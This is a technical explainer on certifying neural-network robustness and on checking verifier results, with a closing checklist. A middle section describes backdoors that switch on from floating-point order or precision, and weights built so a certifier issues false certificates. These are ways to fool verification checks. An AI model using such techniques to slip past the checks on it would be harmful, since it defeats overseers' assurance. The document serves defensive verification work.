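The formula comes from the worst possible arrangement of answers. Moving x a short distance shifts the cloud of noisy copies only slightly, so the share labelled A cannot fall abruptly. It falls fastest if a flat boundary separates A from the other answers and x moves straight towards it. For the share to start at p, the boundary must lie σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. When x reaches the boundary, half the noisy copies lie on each side, and A loses its majority. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter proved that no other arrangement is worse, whatever the model's architecture.

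Nobody knows p exactly, so the procedure estimates it:

1. Run the model on a small sample of noisy copies, such as 100, and note the most common answer.
2. Run it on a large new sample and count how often that answer appears. Reusing the first sample would bias the count.
3. Compute a lower limit on p that is correct with a chosen confidence, such as 99.9%.
4. If the limit is above one half, compute R from it. Otherwise, give no guarantee.

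Even if every run in the large sample gives the same answer, the number of runs limits the radius. At 99.9% confidence and σ = 0.5, the largest possible values are:

| Runs, all with the same answer | Lower limit on p | Radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |

A thousand times as many runs multiplies the radius by only about 2.5. Each certificate also has up to a 0.1% chance of being wrong, so about 10 in every 10,000 could be wrong.

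The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, not the original model. Suppose the one-input toy network, which answers correctly while |x| is below 1.5, also has a defect that makes it answer wrongly between 0.300 and 0.301. With σ = 0.5, about 99.66% of noisy copies of x = 0 still get the correct answer, which gives a radius of 1.35. The smoothed classifier is correct throughout that range, even though the original network is wrong at 0.3005. An engineer who certifies the smoothed classifier must therefore deploy it, which means running the network many times for each answer.

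Smoothing is also poorly suited to some perturbation sets. On CIFAR-10, the ℓ∞ box of radius 2/255 has 3,072 dimensions, and its corners are 0.43 from the centre in Euclidean distance. With σ = 0.5, p must be at least 0.81 to cover the box. At radius 8/255, the corners are 1.74 from the centre, and p must exceed 0.9997. Larger images require a still higher p, because the distance to the corners grows with the square root of the number of input values.

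The advantage of this method is that it scales to large problems. In 2019, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter certified 49% of test images at a radius of 0.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Each image took 100,000 runs and 110 seconds. That radius allows one colour value to change by half its range, but spread evenly over a 224 × 224 image, the change moves each value by only a third of one brightness level.

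A model also has to classify noisy inputs correctly, so Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter trained theirs on noisy images. Carlini and colleagues avoided this training in 2022 by placing a ready-made denoising model in front of a ready-made classifier, and certified 71% of ImageNet images at the same radius. At $0.001 per query, 100,000 runs on a commercial service would cost $100 per image.

Smoothing remained separate from exact verification in 2025 and 2026. The claims in VNN-COMP are about the network as supplied, so a certificate for a smoothed version would not prove or disprove them. None of the 13 entrants in 2026 was a smoothing tool. Related methods, such as the voting and random word deletion mentioned earlier, matter more for language models.

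### Conformal methods

Conformal prediction uses a sample of past results to set a limit that the next result will probably meet. In its simplest form, an engineer draws 999 random inputs from the perturbation set, runs the model on each and records the smallest margin. If the next input comes from the same random process, its margin is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000, so the chance that it is smaller than all the others is at most one in 1,000.

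This holds for any architecture and needs only the model's scores. A stronger version puts an upper bound on the share of low-margin inputs, with a stated confidence. For example, 6,905 samples are enough to be 99.9% confident that at most 0.1% of inputs have a margin below the smallest one seen, regardless of the model's size.

But an attacker doesn't choose inputs at random. In the toy network, the defect between 0.300 and 0.301 takes up 0.05% of the range from −1 to 1. Both guarantees allow a defect this small, and 999 random inputs would miss it about 61% of the time. Conformal methods suit random disturbances such as sensor noise, if the samples come from the same distribution as the noise. They cannot establish local robustness, because it allows no exceptions.

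NNV and its Python successor, n2v, include conformal methods alongside their exact ones. The NNV team says its conformal methods scale better to large networks and inputs.

### Black-box search

SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, is built to find safety violations without looking inside the network. According to Ladner and colleagues, it first spreads test points evenly through the input set, then searches from the points with the most extreme outputs, on the assumption that violations are most likely there. Any violation it finds is as valid as one found by any other tool.

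SobolBox also reports a claim as true when the range of outputs its search has found contains no violation, though the true range may be wider. Sarthak Das, who developed SobolBox, calls these answers high-confidence but unsound.

The competition results show that these methods can look reliable and still fail. On the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, SobolBox reported 115 claims as true and refuted 42, and the organisers recorded no errors. On the networks that generate pictures of cars, the organisers scored two of its answers as incorrect, and the penalties reduced its score on that benchmark to zero. Both sets of networks have only five inputs, which favours search. With thousands of inputs, even a long search covers a tiny part of the input set.

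### The options compared

| Option | Access to the model | Type of guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller perturbation set | Weights and operations | Exhaustive, for the smaller set only | Several verifier runs to find a provable radius |
| More time or better settings | Weights and operations | Exhaustive, for the original claim if the run finishes | Possibly exponential time; tuning on sample claims |
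| Stopping hopeless runs | Weights and the verifier's internal progress | None for stopped claims; finished proofs are unaffected | Full-length runs to train the predictor |
| Certified training | Weights, training data and permission to replace the model | Exhaustive, for the new network, after verification | Retraining, tuning and lower standard accuracy |
| Randomised smoothing | Answers only, though training on noise helps | Every change within a Euclidean radius, with stated confidence, for the smoothed classifier | Up to 100,000 runs per certificate and many runs per deployed answer |
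| Conformal methods | Scores only | A limit on how often random inputs fail | Hundreds to thousands of runs per claim |
| Black-box search | Scores only | Certain if it finds a violation; none otherwise | As many runs as the time limit allows |

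## Checking that the result holds for the deployed model

A completed proof does not guarantee that the deployed model is robust. The proof usually applies to a network that computes with exact real numbers, whereas the deployed network rounds its results, and the verifier may have a bug. Even a correct proof covers only the perturbation set, which may not match the disturbances the system encounters.

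### Rounding and the order of operations

Computers store most network values as floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of significant digits. The common 32-bit format keeps 24 binary digits, so between 2²⁴ (16,777,216) and 2²⁵ it can represent only even numbers. Suppose a neuron adds 1, 1, 2²⁴ and −2²⁴, whose exact sum is 2.

- From left to right, the running total is 1, 2, 2²⁴ + 2 and finally 2. Nothing needs rounding.
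- If the machine starts with 2²⁴, adding 1 gives 2²⁴ + 1, which the format cannot represent and rounds back to 2²⁴. The second 1 disappears in the same way, and the final total is 0.

If the margin is this sum minus 1, the network's output is correct with the first order and wrong with the second. With 64-bit numbers, which keep 53 binary digits, both orders give 2.

Engineers rarely control the order in which a GPU adds numbers. It does many additions in parallel, and their order can depend on the hardware, the software library and how many images the network processes together. On some systems the order changes from run to run.

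A careful verifier rounds its lower bounds down and its upper bounds up so that its own rounding cannot invalidate them. That precaution fails in this example. A verifier that adds from left to right never needs to round, so its lower and upper bounds are both exactly 2, but a machine that starts the sum with 2²⁴ outputs 0.

Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, call a verifier theoretically sound if its bounds contain the exact output, and practically sound if they contain every output that the deployed network can produce. They prove that interval bounds are practically sound when the machine always adds numbers in one known order and the verifier uses the same order and precision. The guarantee no longer holds when the machine may use any order. Trying every order is impossible for long sums, and sorting the numbers by size does not reliably find the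 worst order. Szász and colleagues suspect that finding it is NP-hard.

### Backdoors that depend on the machine

Two attacks from 2021 exploited rounding errors. Zombori and colleagues built a network that causes numerical errors in verifiers, particularly those that use mixed-integer solvers. Jia and Rinard exploited a difference in numerical precision between the verifier and the deployed network.

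Szász and colleagues targeted the deployed network's order of operations as well as its precision. They took an MNIST classifier trained to resist changes of up to 0.1 per pixel and added "detector" neurons, which compute sums like the one above. When a detector's output shows that the network is running in a particular way, it switches on a backdoor that reduces accuracy from 98.11% to 0.11%.

They made two backdoors that respond to precision and three that respond to order. The last of these three is a longer version of the example, with 512 ones instead of two. To see which backdoors would switch on in practice, they ran the networks in eight environments, covering every combination of two software libraries, CPU or GPU, and batches of one or ten images. They then tested ten verifier set-ups on the networks, including β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and the mixed-integer verifier of Tjeng and colleagues.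 A set-up passed if it proved none of the first 100 test images robust.

| Backdoor | Environments that triggered it | Verifier set-ups that passed |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 32-bit or 64-bit, as designed | 0 of 10 |
| First order detector | 5 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| Second order detector | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Third order detector | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

Changing only the number of images processed at once was enough to trigger the first detector's backdoor. With PyTorch on a GPU, the network was right on 98.11% of images when it processed ten at a time and on 0.11% when it processed them one at a time. Every verifier detected this backdoor because the detector's sum needs rounding even in the usual order, which widens the bounds enough to include the harmful output. The four successes on the second detector were partly luck, because those methods don't guarantee them.

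None of the eight environments triggered the third backdoor, so the verifiers' failure on it matters only if some other machine adds the numbers in an unusual order. The precision backdoor matters more in practice, because engineers often verify a network in one number format and run it in another.

### How much rounding matters without an attacker

All of these networks had weights designed to deceive. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) also tested ordinary networks. The experiments used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that works like the grid argument. It accepts an input if its margin exceeds Lε, where L is a Lipschitz constant of the margin and ε is the radius in Euclidean distance. The certifier computes in exact fractions, and Tobler and colleagues formally proved its code correct, so any false result must come from rounding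 in the network.

On three ordinary 32-bit image classifiers, Murray attacked every certified test image at the radius normally used for that model and found no false certificates. False certificates existed for inputs placed almost on the boundary between two classes, but only at radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. With 16-bit numbers, these radii rose to between 0.0004 and 0.009. One brightness level in one pixel is about 0.004, so rounding in low-precision networks can matter for changes as large as those in real images.

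Murray then gave the attacker control of the weights. In the MNIST network, the attacker added a million to every neuron in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect in the output layer. In exact arithmetic the two changes almost cancel, and L does not depend on them. But near one million, neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers are 1/16 apart, so rounding can erase the small differences that separate the classes. Accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still accepted 9,549 of the 10,000 test images. For 24 of these, an attack found an image within the certified radius that the network classified differently. Similar changes to a clothing classifier and a CIFAR-10 classifier produced 204 and 370 false certificates, or 2.5% and 7.9% of those issued.

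Rounding is therefore a small risk for a 32-bit network that an engineer has trained, but a serious one for a network from an untrusted supplier. The engineer could not distinguish the two networks by their accuracy on test images or by their certificates.

### Bounds that account for rounding

One remedy is to bound the rounding error separately. Murray replaces the condition above with

$$\text{margin}(x) > L\varepsilon + D,$$

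where D limits the combined effect of rounding at x and at any other input within ε. A larger L could not do the same job, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are. The method also checks that no value can grow too large for the number format.

This certifier rejected every false certificate from the earlier experiments and took milliseconds per input. It lost few certificates except on CIFAR-10, where measuring the network's rounding errors in a 64-bit run before deployment recovered most of them. Murray checked the theory with the proof assistant Rocq, but the Python program that does the calculations has not been proved correct. The method covers Euclidean distance and fully connected networks with ReLUs, and it is incomplete because it relies on a single Lipschitz constant.

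Branch-and-bound verifiers can instead round every bound outwards, but this is slow or unavailable on much of the hardware they run on. Tsao and Talbot (2026) report in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* that PyRAT guarantees floating-point soundness only on a CPU, because PyTorch gives no control over rounding on a GPU. Their solver, JET, rounds outwards on both CPUs and GPUs.

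Tsao and Talbot compared JET with four verifiers on nine networks made from 3-SAT formulas, with a limit of five minutes each. They turned off the attacks that normally find adversarial examples before the proof begins. On two of the nine problems, α,β-CROWN on a CPU and PyRAT on a GPU each reported a false claim as proved. PyRAT on a CPU made no mistakes but settled only one problem, and JET settled two.

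Nine problems are too few to estimate an error rate. These networks are also unusually sensitive, because only inputs of exactly 0 or 1 count as adversarial examples, and a tiny error is enough to exclude them. In the 2026 competition, with attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN answered all 100 problems of this kind correctly. But the comparison shows that an attack can hide a fault in the proof method by finding the adversarial example before the faulty code runs.

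A third approach is to verify the program that will run. The engineer fixes the order of operations, the precision and the rounding rule, and the verifier follows the same steps. This meets the conditions of Szász and colleagues' positive result. Integer arithmetic makes this easier because integer sums are the same in any order unless they overflow. For a controller with few possible inputs, running every input on the deployed device avoids the problem.

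### Planting adversarial examples to test verifiers

Bugs in a verifier are harder to detect than rounding errors, because nobody knows the right answer to most hard verification problems. If one verifier reports a proof and the others time out, the proof may be a real advance or a mistake.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, made problems with known answers by training networks to contain adversarial examples. For a given input, they choose a random change within the allowed radius and a random wrong class. Training then pursues two goals at once:

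1. The network should give the chosen wrong answer on the changed input, but only by a small margin. A large margin would affect neighbouring inputs and make the example easy to find.
2. The network should answer correctly on the inputs that a PGD attack finds. Training uses attack results from several recent rounds, because fixing the latest one often undid earlier fixes.

Zhou and colleagues then run a stronger attack and discard any planted examples it finds. They also include inputs with no planted example. Otherwise a developer would know that every claim was false and could pass the test by never reporting a proof. The 2025 competition had this weakness, since *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* states that all its SoundnessBench claims were false.

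The collection contains 206 hidden adversarial examples in 26 networks, including fully connected networks, convolutional networks and vision transformers. It exposed bugs in α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT, three of the most established verifiers. A verifier that passes could still have bugs in operations or settings that these networks do not use.

### Incorrect answers in the 2026 competition

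Ladner and colleagues list how often each verifier gave an incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid adversarial example.

| Verifier | Errors | Where they occurred |
|---|---|---|
| Agate | 955 | 17 benchmarks |
| NeuralSAT | 94 | 86 in sentence classification, 8 in SoundnessBench |
| nnenum | 58 | 54 in sentence classification, 4 elsewhere |
| SuperSimple | 14 | 3-SAT formulas |
| ACT | 10 | 7 in distribution shift, 3 in ACAS Xu |
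| SobolBox | 2 | Generated pictures of cars |
| CORA | 1 | 3-SAT formulas |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | SoundnessBench |

The other five entrants, including Vibecheck and PyRAT, had none.

These totals combine false proofs, which could lead someone to deploy an unsafe network, with invalid adversarial examples, which are false alarms that anyone can detect by running the network. Agate's developer, David Shriver, traced its invalid examples to a last-minute bug in the code that prepares them for output. The published totals do not separate the two kinds of error for NeuralSAT or nnenum, so they do not show how many of the 94 errors were false proofs.

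A verifier's rank also does not measure its soundness. On the sentence benchmark, NeuralSAT earned 9,630 points for correct answers and lost 12,900 for 86 errors. A negative benchmark total counts as zero, so NeuralSAT still finished fourth overall.

SoundnessBench is more informative because it was built to catch false proofs. Five verifiers each proved 14 of its 60 claims, and α,β-CROWN refuted 45 others. PyRAT refuted seven and left 39 undecided, as a sound verifier should when it cannot find a hidden adversarial example.

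### When an adversarial example counts

Rounding also makes refutations harder to check. Earlier competitions accepted adversarial examples that violated the claim's conditions by up to a small tolerance. This effectively enlarged the perturbation set, so one verifier could prove a claim while another "refuted" it with an input just outside the set, and both could count as correct.

In 2026 the organisers ran every submitted input through one fixed version of ONNX Runtime. The input now has to lie inside the perturbation set with no tolerance. If the output also violates the claim with no tolerance, the refutation stands and any verifier that reported a proof loses points. If the output violates the claim only with a tolerance of 10⁻⁴, the refutation earns full points but does not take points from verifiers that reported a proof.

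Suppose the smallest margin in the set is 0.00005, so the claim is true. A verifier that proves the claim scores under the new rule, but so does one that returns the input with that margin as a counterexample, because the margin is within the tolerance. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that the reference software also rounds, so another machine might classify such borderline inputs differently.

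### A result that the scoring could not check

Nobody has a counterexample to the claims in the vision-transformer benchmark. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved, and α,β-CROWN came next with 123.

Under the rules, a proof counts as correct unless some tool produces a valid adversarial example. No tool produced one for any of the 200 claims, so ACT received full marks. The benchmark's designers had made this outcome likely by removing every image on which a PGD attack with 1,000 restarts succeeded. They warn that the filtered benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers, and recommend SoundnessBench for that purpose.

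There are good reasons to doubt the result. On CIFAR-100, ACT proved 35 claims about convolutional ReLU networks, while α,β-CROWN proved 127, so it would be surprising if ACT were so much stronger on a harder architecture. On the distribution-shift benchmark, all seven of ACT's errors concerned claims that other verifiers had refuted, and ACT had either accepted the false claim or returned an invalid adversarial example.

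According to Zhou and colleagues, Marabou reported proofs for every claim in the 2023 competition's vision-transformer benchmark. The organisers later found these results unsound because of problems with an external solver.

ACT's 200 claims may all be true, since strong attacks failed on every image. But its reported proofs could still be invalid, and the competition had no way to inspect them. Running ACT on SoundnessBench's vision transformers would test it directly, as would a longer attack on the 77 claims that α,β-CROWN left undecided.

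### Certificates that a separate program can check

A verifier can write out its proofs as certificates. A small, separate program then checks each step, so the user has to trust only that program.

Omri Isac and colleagues developed such certificates in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022). A certificate is a tree that records how the verifier split the problem. At each final case, or leaf, it lists multipliers that turn the case's conditions into an obvious contradiction. The Farkas lemma, a standard result about linear inequalities, guarantees that these multipliers exist.

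Take the earlier two-neuron example in the case where both neurons are on and the margin is 2.5 − 2x₁. An adversarial example would need

$$2.5 - 2x_1 \le 0 \qquad\text{and}\qquad x_1 \le 1 .$$

Multiplying the first condition by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives 2.5 ≤ 2, which is false. The certificate for this leaf is the pair of multipliers, 1 and 2. The checker does this arithmetic and confirms the contradiction. It also checks that every split covers both z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0, so that no case is missing.

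The checker computes one weighted sum for each leaf and does not have to search, choose splits or improve bounds. It also avoids division, which makes it less prone to rounding errors. If a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong conclusion, the checker finds no contradiction at some leaf and warns the user.

The main drawback of the certificate is its size, because it needs a leaf for every final case. Reluplex used about 1.5 million splits to prove one property of 41 aircraft networks. If each leaf stored 1,000 multipliers of eight bytes, those certificates would take up about 12 gigabytes. A format that stayed short for every true claim would prove that NP equals coNP, settling a major open question in complexity theory.

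The checker can also have faults. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) points out that Marabou's built-in checker is written in C++ and uses floating-point numbers. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a replacement written in Imandra, a programming language with a built-in theorem prover, and includes a machine-checked proof of the Farkas lemma. An earlier paper on the same project, *Towards a Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2023), describes a checker with unlimited precision. Greater reliability usually makes checking slower, so this checker offers several modes that balance reliability and speed.

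Most competition entrants do not yet supply certificates. In 2025, Hai Duong, ThanhVu Nguyen and Matthew Dwyer, who develop NeuralSAT, published work at NeurIPS on generating and checking them. Ladner and colleagues list mandatory certificates for proofs as a long-term goal of the competition. Requiring them would have settled the dispute over ACT's proofs.

A valid certificate still describes the network as it would behave in exact arithmetic. Tobler and colleagues' certifier was formally proved correct and made no rounding errors of its own, yet Murray found that it issued false certificates, because rounding made the network that ran slightly different from the one it certified.

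### Adversarial examples with arguable labels

A refutation can also mislead if a person might give the same "wrong" answer. A badly written 0 may look like a 6, so a network that switches between the two has not clearly failed.

Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*. They ran α,β-CROWN on three MNIST and three CIFAR-10 networks, then ran each adversarial example through other classifiers, nine for MNIST and 13 for CIFAR-10. They counted an example as arguable if about 30% of these classifiers gave the same new answer as the network. By this measure, 190 of 3,320 MNIST examples (5.7%) and 75 of 2,231 CIFAR-10 examples (3.4%) were arguable.

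The panel made mistakes in both directions. Afzal and colleagues inspected the 695 examples for one MNIST network by eye. Of the 48 examples the panel had labelled arguable, they judged 35 to be arguable and 13 to be real errors. They also judged 44 of the other 647 to be arguable, which brought the total to 79, or 11.4%.

They then had the verifier check a more lenient claim for this network, one that allowed any label the panel considered reasonable for the original image. The number of images proved robust rose only from 294 to 307. Most images with an arguable adversarial example therefore also had a clearer one, which the verifier had not needed to find. An arguable label is a reason to rerun the verifier with a better claim before dismissing the refutation.

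The radius was 0.03, or less than eight brightness levels out of 255, which is too little to turn one digit into another. Most of the ambiguous images were already ambiguous before they were changed. At much larger radii, the changes can alter what an image shows, and a robust network would then give the same answer to images that should get different ones.

### From pixel changes to real disturbances

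A network can be provably robust to a change of 2/255 in every pixel and still fail when the camera tilts or someone rephrases a question. Ladner and colleagues describe three competition benchmarks meant to cover disturbances closer to these.

MetaRoom covers camera motion. Its designers scanned rooms as dense point clouds, from which software can calculate what a camera would see from any position. For a small movement, they find the lowest and highest value of each pixel and give these ranges to a verifier. α,β-CROWN proved 93 of the 100 claims and refuted six.

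However, the movements are small, such as 0.01 millimetres forwards or backwards, or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. A robot travelling at one metre per second covers 0.01 millimetres in ten microseconds. Each proof covers that distance in both directions, so it would take about 500 proofs placed end to end to cover one centimetre along one axis. These proofs would also rely on a scan of the room, which does not include a person walking past or a change in lighting.

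The safeNLP benchmark covers changes of wording in questions about whether the user is talking to a robot and in requests for medical advice. Its designers altered letters and words in each sentence and had a language model rephrase it. They used another model, Sentence-BERT, to turn every version into a vector, and took the smallest box around the vectors as the perturbation set. The verifier has to prove or refute the claim that a small classifier gives the same answer throughout the box. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck each settled all 1,080 claims, proving 418 and refuting 662.

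Neither a proof nor a refutation applies directly to sentences. A new paraphrase may produce a vector outside the box, where the proof does not apply. A refutation may rest on a vector inside the box that no sentence produces. The proof also covers only the small classifier, because the verifier does not analyse Sentence-BERT.

The distribution-shift benchmark uses a neural network to generate sheared versions of handwritten digits, and joins this generator to the classifier so that the verifier can check both together. Six verifiers settled all 72 of its claims. The guarantee covers the distortions that the generator can produce, which may differ from those in real handwriting.

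All three benchmarks replace a vague question about the world with a precise one about numbers. The verifier can compute an exact answer to the numerical question, but only measurements of the real disturbance can show how closely that question matches the original one.

### A checklist for judging a claimed proof

1. Match the proof to the deployed weights file by its checksum. If the weights have changed, the proof needs updating.
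2. List everything that happens to an input before it reaches the verified network, such as resizing, rescaling or conversion to vectors. The proof does not cover those steps unless the verifier analysed them.
3. Translate the perturbation set into physical terms, such as millimetres of camera movement, and compare it with measured disturbances.
4. Count only answers from a sound method as proofs. Keep timeouts, "unknown" and high-confidence answers separate.
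5. Ask for the proved lower bound on the margin. A bound of 0.1 usually leaves room for rounding in an ordinary 32-bit network, while 0.000001 may not. For low-precision networks or weights from an untrusted source, ask for a bound that includes rounding.
6. Run the original inputs on the deployed hardware with different batch sizes. Large differences in the scores suggest that the order of operations matters.
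7. Rerun each adversarial example on the deployed system and look at it. If its label is arguable, search for another one with a claim that allows the reasonable labels.
8. Test the same version of the verifier, with the same settings, on networks of the same type with planted adversarial examples. Do this once with its attacks switched off, so that the proof code has to run.
9. Have a separate program check the certificate. If there is none, repeat the proof with a verifier that does not share the first one's code. α,β-CROWN and SuperSimple, for example, both use auto_LiRPA, so a bug there could affect both.
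10. If one verifier proves far more than all the others, attack the disputed claims for longer before accepting its result.
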